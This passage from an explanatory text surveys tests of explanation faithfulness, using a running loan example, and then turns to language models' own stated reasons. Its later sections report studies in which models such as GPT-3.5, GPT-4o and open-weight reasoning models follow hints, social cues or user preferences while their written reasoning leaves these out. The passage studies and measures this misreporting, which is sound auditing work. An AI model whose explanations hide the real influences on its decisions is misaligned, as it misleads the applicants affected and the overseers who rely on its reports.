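The equations are the most debatable part of the benchmark. The one for education codes Black, Hispanic, White and Asian applicants as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gives more education to applicants with higher codes. Toker and colleagues argue that the equations need not be realistic, because the aim is to explain the model, not the world. This is a good defence for effects that hold the other concepts fixed, because they depend mainly on the explained model, but it is weaker for LIBERTy's effects, which include the consequences of each change. If jobs did not lead to savings, the effect of a job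 on our applicant's result would be 0.30 instead of 0.375, even though Model E would be the same. A method's score can therefore depend on the equations the researchers chose. Bjøru and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and ask people to interpret an explanation under the same assumptions that produced it.

This matters for claims about discrimination. In the job applications, race was among the three concepts with the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgements, but neither fine-tuned matching nor generated counterfactuals ranked it in the top three. An auditor could not conclude from this effect that GPT-4o judges people by race, because changing an applicant's race in this dataset can also change their education. The auditor would have to measure the direct effect of race. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o is unusually insensitive to demographic concepts, probably because its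 developers trained it to be. Yet in the interviews with nurses, it responded more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

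## Testing faithfulness when the true causes are unknown

Toker and colleagues could score explanations because they had invented the job applicants and knew how each concept affected the others. A lender with an ordinary model and real applicants doesn't know these effects. If its software reports that the job entry mattered most in a refusal, the lender has no known answer to compare that with.

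Someone who sees a strange explanation cannot tell from it whether the explanation is wrong or the model is, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI*. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. In most of these tests, they derive a prediction from the explanation, such as that removing a certain entry from the input will change the output a lot, and run the model to check it. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations and sorted the tests into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which to use.

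### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests for explanations that rank the pixels of a picture by importance. The deletion test removes pixels in that order, most important first, and records the model's probability for its original label after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture and restores pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The score for either test is the area under the resulting curve. With n equal steps and straight lines between them, this is

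score = (1/n) Σ over i from 1 to n of (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ)/2

where pᵢ is the probability after step i. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are good.

The loan form has two entries, so a deletion test takes two steps. Our applicant has no job and no savings. Model B, which approves people if and only if they have a job, refuses her with probability 1. Suppose an explanation ranks her job entry first, and the software replaces each removed entry with entries drawn from all applicants. Half of them have a job, so removing the job entry lowers the probability of refusal to 0.5. Removing the savings entry as well has no further effect. The deletion score is 0.625. An explanation that ranked savings first would score 0.875. Lower scores are better, so the explanation that ranks the job first correctly gets the better score.

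The result depends on how the software fills the gap. If it draws the missing job entry only from applicants without savings, 20% of whom have a job, removing the entry moves the expected output by 0.2. The two rankings then score 0.775 and 0.875, a much smaller difference. If the software fills every gap with "no", nothing changes, because her entries are already "no", and both rankings score 1. Marginal and conditional Shapley values also differ in how they fill gaps, so a deletion test, which requires the same choice, cannot show which of them is right.

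Deletion can also miss joint causes. Model C requires both a job and savings, and our applicant has neither. Removing either entry while the other stays at "no" changes nothing, so someone who removed one entry at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both moves the expected output by 0.4, because 40% of applicants have both. The 0.4 depends on how the removed entries are filled in. Software that filled them independently would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

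Gaps in pictures can be filled in more ways, and more can go wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of restoring pixels on a plain background. If the restored region happens to be oval, the model may classify it as a balloon. Starting from a blurred picture makes this less likely, because there are fewer sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion, however, because a good model can often infer the details of a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they set deleted pixels to a constant value instead. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that one score compares the picture with a blurred version and the other compares it with constant pixel values.

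Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to compare their own method, RISE, with three others on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With the image model ResNet50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a late layer of the network to highlight regions, scored 0.123 and 0.677. The four methods ranked in the same order on both tests. Some of RISE's lead may come from the way it masks random parts of a picture and records the model's probability for the label, which is nearly what the deletion test does.

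The two tests can rank explanations differently. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion gives better scores to explanations that concentrate on small areas, while insertion gives better scores to more spread-out ones, because these restore more of the secondary information. This would explain why RISE does best on insertion while the paper's own method does best on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because it tests the model on inputs close to the original picture. This is true only of the early steps, since a complete deletion curve ends with a blank picture. Stopping early would help. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) lists studies that used only 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, but scores from studies with different stopping points are not comparable.

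### Removal and keep-only scores

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the words that support the correct answer. They also defined two measures of faithfulness that don't depend on these marks:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here m is the model's probability for its original answer, x is the full text, and r is the set of words that the explanation selects. Comprehensiveness measures how much this probability drops when the selected words are removed, and should be high. Sufficiency measures how much it drops when only the selected words are kept, so it should be low, despite its name. It is unrelated to the probability of sufficiency. If an explanation ranks all the words, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

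"No job" passes the keep-only test as an explanation of Model C's refusal but fails the removal test. Refusal is still certain if we keep only the job entry. It is also still certain if we remove that entry, because the applicant has no savings, so the explanation scores 0 on the removal test. An explanation that names both entries passes both tests, with a comprehensiveness of 0.4. An explanation that gives only one of several sufficient reasons can therefore pass the keep-only test, but it usually fails the removal test.

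DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention weights with a baseline that scored words at random. Attention weights are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. LIME generally did best. On a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, removing the words LIME scored highest lowered the probability the model gave its answer by 0.44 on average. The drop was 0.11 for attention weights, hardly more than the 0.08 for random scores.

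Attention often matched people's marks better, though. On film reviews, its agreement with the marked words was 0.42, compared with 0.28 for LIME, where 1 would be perfect. But LIME did better on the removal test, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.13, and the two did about equally well on the keep-only test. Someone judging the explanations only by their agreement with people would have chosen attention. As with RISE, removal tests may favor LIME because it also works by deleting words.

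Their results also show that the two tests often conflict. Gradients beat attention on the removal test in all seven datasets but lost to it on the keep-only test in five. Some of the differences are small, but reporting only one test could make either method look better, depending on which test was chosen.

Another odd result comes from a reading-comprehension dataset, where the model's average confidence in its original answer was 0.08 higher when it saw only LIME's top words than when it saw the whole text. The missing words may have been evidence against the answer, or the model's probabilities may mean little when it reads fragments, since it learned from complete passages. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

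### Infidelity

Deletion curves depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks features. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the scores themselves. Someone chooses a set of changes to the input, uses the scores to predict how much each change will move the output, and compares the predictions with what the model does:

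infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is the amount subtracted from each feature, and Φ is the list of scores. Their product I · Φ is the predicted change in the output, and E is the average over the chosen changes. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was exactly right.

For our applicant under Model C, let each score be the predicted rise in the output when that entry changes from "no" to "yes". The best scores depend on which changes we try.

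| Changes tried | Best scores for job and savings | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Job alone, savings alone | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both together | Any two that add up to 1 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.11 |

When the test changes only one entry at a time, the best explanation gives neither entry any importance. When it only changes both entries together, giving all the importance to the job is as good as dividing it equally. Only the last row shows that no pair of scores fully describes Model C, because the lowest possible infidelity there is above 0.

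Yeh and colleagues prove that several methods are each optimal for some set of changes. Gradients are best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and rescaled Shapley values are best for a particular way of removing groups of features. In their experiments, SHAP had the lowest infidelity for the changes that match its formula. When they instead removed square patches from small photographs, SHAP had an infidelity of 5.78, compared with 2.27 for an explanation designed for square patches and about 16 for gradients.

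So infidelity cannot be used to determine which method is most faithful in general. It is useful when someone already knows which changes to the input matter. Yeh and colleagues chose to remove squares of pixels because we learn little from removing scattered pixels when their neighbours contain almost the same information. A lender might test changes that match the mistakes clerks commonly make on its forms.

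They also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. People often want explanations to be stable, but stability is no evidence of faithfulness because, as they point out, the most stable explanation possible is one that is the same for every input.

### Removing features and retraining

All these tests may run the model on inputs unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much this can matter in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 77% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 64%. Most of the information needed to recognise the pictures was therefore still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the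 altered pictures were unlike those it was trained on.

They therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five times for each percentage.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

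The result at each percentage t is the drop in accuracy, accuracy(0) − accuracy(t). A good ranking should cause a larger drop than a random one.

To check the test itself, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained information about the label, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so an ordinary deletion test would have given the worst possible explanation a high score. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all 12 useless features.

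On three large image datasets, the rankings from gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network) were no better than random. The only methods that beat random rankings repeat one of these calculations on noisy copies of the image and either average the squared scores or measure how much the scores vary.

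The main objection to ROAR is that it tests newly trained networks instead of the model being explained. Suppose the loan form also asks for the employer's name, which people without a job leave blank. Model B ignores this field and uses only the job entry. If we delete the job entry from every form and train a new model to reproduce Model B's decisions, it will learn to check whether the employer's name is blank and make no mistakes. ROAR would show no loss of accuracy from removing the job entry, even though changing that entry is the only way to reverse Model B's decision.

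Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide one another. They recommend testing many removal percentages, so that a sudden loss of accuracy shows when the last redundant feature has gone. This helps show what information the data contain, but not which of the redundant features the original model used, so ROAR is a poor test of an explanation for a single refusal. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well an explanation method finds the key features of a dataset.

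ROAR also has a bias unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered explanations without using the model or the data, so the changes could not add information about how the model decides. The altered explanations often scored better than the originals. Song and colleagues attribute this to a preference for blurry explanations, which they found on three image datasets and in ROAD, a variant of the test. This fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing one method's explanations improved its ROAR results to match those of two slightly better methods. Blurry explanations may do well because they cause whole regions to be removed, leaving fewer nearby pixels from which a new network could recover what is missing. Anyone using ROAR should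 therefore blur all the explanations equally before comparing them, or at least check whether blurring changes their ranking.

### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) examines the more basic question of whether an explanation depends on the model at all. It shows that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any trained model, produces images that look much like some popular explanations and that people could easily find convincing.

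Their test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. After each step, it explains the same picture again and compares the new ranking of the pixels with the original one. One measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which, if there are no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In another version of the test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

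Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their explanations changed a lot when the model's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its explanations stayed almost the same even after every layer was random. Such a method cannot help anyone find a fault in a model, since it would produce nearly the same picture with or without the fault.

For integrated gradients, the result depends on whether the comparison keeps the scores' plus and minus signs. The method multiplies by the input, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when the weights are random. The rankings stayed similar when signs were ignored, but their correlation fell to about 0 almost immediately when signs were kept. Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomised only the last layer of a network, with correlations of 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without. Software that displays only the size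 of each score therefore discards the signs, which are the part of the explanation that depends most on the model.

Passing this test is much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful than failing it is that the explanation is unfaithful. Suppose we replace Model B with Model A, which uses only savings. Our applicant's conditional Shapley values for the job and savings are then swapped. Because the values change with the model, they pass the test, even though they wrongly attribute part of Model B's refusal to savings, which that model ignores.

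Later work has also questioned what a change in the explanation means. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth, which would add noise to its gradients and could change the explanation. The result also depends on how the random weights are drawn.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's results also depend on the pictures. Each picture in its experiments contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their explanations looked different from those for a random network. Guided backpropagation therefore passed on these pictures, and the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.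 When a picture contains only one object, an outline of that object looks right for almost any model, so it is harder to tell whether a method's explanations depend on the model.

### Planting the answer

Pictures with two objects are an example of a planted answer, where researchers build the data or the model so that they know which feature determines the output. They can then calculate how many of an explanation's k highest-ranked features the model really uses:

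precision = (number of the top k features that the model uses) / k

The loan models also have planted answers, and they show a weakness of this score. For our applicant under Model B, marginal and conditional Shapley values both rank the job first, so both have a precision of 1 when k is 1. To detect that the conditional values are wrong, we also have to check that features the model ignores get a value of 0.

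With a trained model, researchers have to check that the planted answer is right, because the model may have learned something else. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one network on pictures that always matched their captions. For the second network, they replaced the animal with a random one 60% of the time, so that the caption was a better guide. They then tested both networks on each half separately. The first got 90% right from the animal and 50% from the caption, which is no better than guessing. The second got 98% right from the caption and 50% from the animal.

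They showed explanations of the two networks to 16 people and asked which half each network relied on. With gradients, smoothed gradients and integrated gradients, people were right 47% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. With an explanation designed to minimize infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. Across the four methods, lower infidelity went with better answers, which is some evidence that infidelity measures something real. But that last method worked by removing either the left or the right half of the picture, the same two options people had to choose between. It would probably do less well if nobody knew in advance which regions to compare.

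Planted answers can also be used to check the faithfulness tests themselves. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) deliberately produces unfaithful explanations by withholding most of the relevant information from the program that writes them. A good measure of faithfulness should give these explanations worse scores. Hooker and colleagues' reversed ranking serves the same purpose, and the ordinary deletion test failed that check. With little effort, a lender could run its preferred test on a reversed ranking and a random one, and choose another test if either scored well.

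Planted answers are usually simple, so a method that finds the one object that matters in a test may still fail on a model that combines hundreds of features. LIBERTy plants a more complicated structure, but its results depend on its invented equations.

### Conflicting results for one method

These tests are difficult to combine into a single verdict, as the results for guided backpropagation show. The method failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test and did no better than a random ranking in ROAR. But in Yeh and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, its infidelity was 0.15, lower than the 0.25 for plain gradients and the 0.24 for integrated gradients. It also correctly identified the deciding object in the pictures with two objects.

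These results do not strictly contradict one another, because they come from different networks and pictures, and the tests measure different things. A method could outline whichever object is in the picture and still predict fairly well how removing part of that object changes the output. But calling the method "faithful" because it did well on one of the tests would be misleading.

In the wider literature, evaluations on the same benchmarks have also reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful, according to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey. Part of the confusion comes from inconsistent vocabulary. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found papers using one name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity.

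Subhash and colleagues suggest choosing the properties an explanation needs based on how people will use it. A loan applicant needs every feature on the list to affect the decision, because she may spend months trying to change it. A scientist looking for new ideas may not mind a few false leads, but would not want to miss a real one. The loan form is short enough for the lender to run its model on every altered version, so indirect tests are more useful for pictures and long texts, where nobody can try every combination.

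### Claims about parts of a model

The tests so far concern inputs, but a developer may claim that a certain part of a network stores a certain fact. Suppose Model C is a neural network, and the developer thinks one of its internal numbers records whether the applicant has a job, while the network processes savings separately. She can test this by copying that number from the network's run on one applicant into its run on another. If she copies it from someone with only a job to someone with only savings, the network should approve the loan. Her score is the share of these tests whose results she predicted correctly.

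There are four kinds of applicant and so 16 possible swaps. If she is right, she will predict all 16 outcomes correctly. A rival might claim that the number records whether the applicant has both a job and savings, and that it alone determines the decision. He would predict 12 of the 16 correctly, or 75%, which is no better than someone who predicted a refusal every time.

In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate such parts in language models. A method that learns from swaps like these was the best at finding where a model stores a particular variable. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal numbers into more meaningful pieces, worked no better than using the original numbers.

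Even an explanation that makes perfect predictions may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues searched through all the candidate explanations of very small networks that compute logical functions. They found that different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could pass the same swap test. For example, a network might carry out Model C's check in two separate places and approve an applicant only if both checks pass. Either place alone would reproduce every decision, so two developers could each identify a different place as the one that makes the decision, and both explanations would pass a keep-only test.

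### Choosing and reporting a test

Whoever reports one of these tests should state the fill or the changes used, and give the score of a random explanation for comparison.

| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Removing the top-ranked features changes the output quickly | Whether another fill would give the same result, and whether strange inputs caused the change |
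| Insertion curve | Restoring the top-ranked features quickly brings the output back | Whether other features would do so equally well |
| Removal score (comprehensiveness) | The output depends on the selected features even when the rest remain | Which of the selected features matter, and whether the gaps themselves confused the model |
| Keep-only score (sufficiency) | The selected features are enough for the output | Whether there are other sufficient reasons |
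| Infidelity | The scores predict the effects of the chosen changes | Whether they predict the effects of any other changes |
| Removal and retraining (ROAR) | New models cannot fully replace the information in the removed features | Whether the original model used those features |
| Randomised weights or labels | The explanation depends on what the model has learned | Whether the explanation is correct |
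| Planted answer | The method finds a known cause in a model built for the purpose | Whether it works on more complicated models |
| Swapped internal numbers | The claim predicts the results of the swaps tried | Whether a different claim predicts them equally well, and what happens on other inputs |

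## Checking reasons that a language model gives in words

The methods tested so far are separate programs that examine a model. A language model can also explain its own decision, for example by writing that it refused an applicant because she has no savings. This is a causal claim, so the lender can test it by changing her savings in the application and running the model again. The lender can also test the causal claims in a chain of thought, the working that a language model writes before its answer, in this way.

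Such an explanation can include a factor that made no difference or leave out one that did. The lender changes factors that the explanation mentions to find any that were wrongly included, and changes other factors to find any that were left out.

### Thirty changed decisions and three mentions

Suppose Model F is a language model that reads an applicant's letter, approves or refuses the loan, and writes its reasons. The lender takes 100 letters that Model F approved and adds the same line to each, stating that a staff member would refuse the applicant. Model F now refuses 30 of the 100 loans. Someone then checks whether each new explanation mentions the added line.

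| | Mentions the comment | Does not mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Decision stayed the same | 2 | 68 | 70 |

The comment changed the decision in 30 cases, and the explanations mention it in 3 of them (10%). Suppose most of the other 27 cite a lack of savings. A lack of savings cannot have been enough for a refusal, because Model F approved the same letters before the lender added the comment.

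*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this test to train models. It labels each case by whether a factor influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentions it, and rewards the model when the two labels agree. Here the labels agree for 71 letters (3 + 68), but they would agree for 70 even if the model never mentioned the comment, so the 10% is much more informative than the overall agreement.

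### Comparing stated and actual influences

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem that a language model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts how they inserted text into prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention the added text.

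Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example inspired by that work. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or traits in 85% of trials and age in 62%, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else. GPT-3.5 chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

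To measure such mismatches, Matton and colleagues compare two numbers for each concept in a question. One is the concept's actual effect on the answers:

effect = average over alternative values c′ of D_KL(P(answer | question with c′) ‖ P(answer | original question))

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 if they are the same. For gender in the nurse example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42. The other number is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence, here 0. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts.

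Researchers used GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They collected 50 responses to each version. On 30 ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These figures are too uncertain to rank the models, since the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order.

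In one question that Matton and colleagues tested, a rich man checked an oven and a low-income man asked for help with measurements, and GPT-4o was asked who was generally incompetent. It almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. They suggest that safety training makes the model avoid judging people when their social status is given, and that its explanations do not mention this.

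GPT-3.5's explanations omitted such caution less often but social bias more often, so the model with the best score may have had the more harmful omissions. The score also does not measure how often explanations mention influences overall. If a model mentioned every concept a tenth as often, the correlation would be the same.

### Hints given to reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence them. But the measured rate depends on which text is checked and who judges whether it mentions a cue.

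In tests of open-weight reasoning models, *Lie to Me* (2026) found that hints acknowledged in a model's reasoning were often missing from its answer. The comparison relied on keyword matching, so the size of this gap is less certain than its direction. The gap matters to a loan applicant, who would probably see only the answer. The overall share of explanations rated faithful was 69.7% when one language model judged them and 82.6% with a different automatic procedure.

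Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their 5,000 test prompts contain signs of what the user would like to hear. In one, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt reveals the user's politics. The sign appears either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's emails, and is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material from which the model has to infer it.

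They require more than a mention. The chain of thought must record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculate the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording this:

unacknowledged share = share that follow × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

For Model F, treating any mention of the comment as enough, this would be 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27.

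Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received it. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). The unacknowledged share was 3 to 21 points higher. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. A gap of 13 to 14 points remained after an adjustment for how clear the models found each text, so the difficulty of understanding raw material does not fully explain the difference.

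A lender should therefore test Model F with the staff comment where it would normally appear. If Model F looks up comments in a database, a test that puts them in the applicant's letter could make its explanations seem more complete than they are.

Some of the counted matches may be coincidences. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue, but each topic has two sides, so a model that newly picks a side may match the user's preference by chance. The cue would then not have influenced the choice, and the model would have nothing to acknowledge. If models use information from tools less often, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches in those cases and could account for part of the gap.

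Asking for better explanations did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between the unacknowledged shares for tools and user messages shrank for seven models but grew for four. For some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models acknowledged preferences in the user's message less often.

Their results also depend on which model judges the chains of thought. The main results used Claude Haiku 4.5. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, found more acknowledgements for every model, but the main comparisons still held. The judge's errors matter most when acknowledgements are rare. For example, only 3 of Model F's 30 explanations mention the comment, and a judge that was wrong 20% of the time would misread about 6 of the 30.

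### What changing the input can miss

An edit may change more than one thing. The staff comment also makes the letter longer and shows that someone has already read it, and either could affect Model F's decisions. The lender can check this by instead adding a neutral comment that records only that a member of staff has read the letter. If this changes 6 of the 100 decisions, about 24 of the 30 changes are due to the negative opinion. The 6 would include any decisions that changed by chance, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even if all 3 mentions were among the 24, only 12.5% of the explanations for those decisions would mention the opinion.

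Concepts are harder to isolate than an added line, since several parts of a letter can indicate that its writer has a job. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once. They also found occasional errors in the questions GPT-4o rewrote. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) avoids unnatural inputs by intervening inside the model and checking whether the same internal causes produce both the explanation and the answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

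A stated reason can also be true even if changing it leaves the answer the same. Suppose Model F approves a letter in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 60 of 100 when the letter is changed so that the writer has no savings. Savings affect the decision, but a test that ran each version once would usually get the same answer for both. Running each version many times and comparing how often the model approves, as Matton and colleagues did with their models' answers, would reveal the effect.

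More runs do not help if the model has several sufficient reasons. Suppose Model F follows Model C's rule, refuses our first applicant and gives her lack of a job as the reason. Because she also has no savings, the model would still refuse her if we changed the letter to say she has a job, so a simple test would count the explanation as unfaithful. But a keep-only test would show that her lack of a job was enough for a refusal.

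The right test depends on what the explanation claims. "You were refused because you have no job" could mean that lacking a job is enough for a refusal, or that she would have got the loan if she had one. In this example, only the first is true. The lender could remove the ambiguity by asking Model F to state what change would have led to approval. This ambiguity does not excuse the 27 explanations that omitted the comment, because in those cases the comment made the difference.

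Asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem and argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves. A lender can at least compare Model F's decisions with and without the request for an explanation. If they differ, the lender should test the model with whichever prompt it uses for real applicants.

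### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that omits one influence may still describe others correctly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no short text could describe everything that happens in a large network.

They first repeated the usual test on three small language models, using hints such as a line attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. Among the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought left out the hint, whatever the model, dataset or type of hint. They then applied two other tests to these silent cases:

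- **Filler tokens** replaces the chain of thought with dots. If the answer changes, the chain of thought counts as faithful because the answer depended on it. In many settings, over 20% of the silent cases passed, and in one 60% did.
- **Unlearning** retrains the model to forget one step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the models, at least half of the silent cases that could be tested passed on every dataset and with every hint.

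Passing these tests shows that the written reasoning, or knowledge related to it, affects the answer, but not that the reasoning includes everything important. Zaman and Srivastava also report that a chain of thought can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. For example, the staff comment might lead Model F to write at length about missing savings, and that text might then lead to the refusal. "No savings" would be part of the cause, but an applicant who read the reasoning would not learn about the comment.

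Their other argument is that models often mention the hint if they get more attempts. They drew 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the suggested answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint and 16 attempts, this chance was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, extra attempts made little difference.

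The 90% is less reassuring for an applicant, who receives only one explanation. If each explanation from Model F had a 10% chance of mentioning the comment, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but the applicant's explanation would still omit the comment nine times out of ten. Repeated sampling is more useful to an auditor, who can read all 16 explanations and investigate anything that appears in even one.

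*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers better evidence that these explanations contain real information. For every model tested, a second language model predicted the first model's answers to altered questions more accurately when it could read the first model's explanations. The explanations could still have serious omissions. For example, an explanation that mentions savings can help predict the effect of savings while leaving out the effect of a staff comment.

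### Testing the tests

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), also by Zaman and Srivastava, introduces Causal Diagnosticity, a method for finding out which of the many faithfulness metrics can distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. It uses the same idea as the example of Models A and B, which both refuse our first applicant but for different reasons. The explanation "She has no savings" is faithful to Model A but not to Model B.

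Zaman and Srivastava create such pairs by editing what a language model treats as fact. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one edited version treats her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both should answer no. An explanation that calls her a researcher is then faithful to the first version, while one that calls her a lawyer is not. A good metric, applied to the first version, should give the researcher explanation a higher score. The metric's diagnosticity is

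D = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A metric that assigned scores at random would average 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | What it does | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
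| Early answering | Cuts the explanation short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
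| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The filler-tokens metric did best overall and was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Several other metrics were near or below 0.5, so a high score on one of them is little evidence that an explanation is faithful.

The filler-token version of the metric measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when dots replace the explanation. The dots are almost the same whichever explanation they replace, so the comparison mostly depends on which explanation makes the model more confident. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the false facts in the prompt. A model may be more confident after reading an explanation that agrees with its prompt. If so, the metric might do worse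 at detecting subtler kinds of unfaithfulness.

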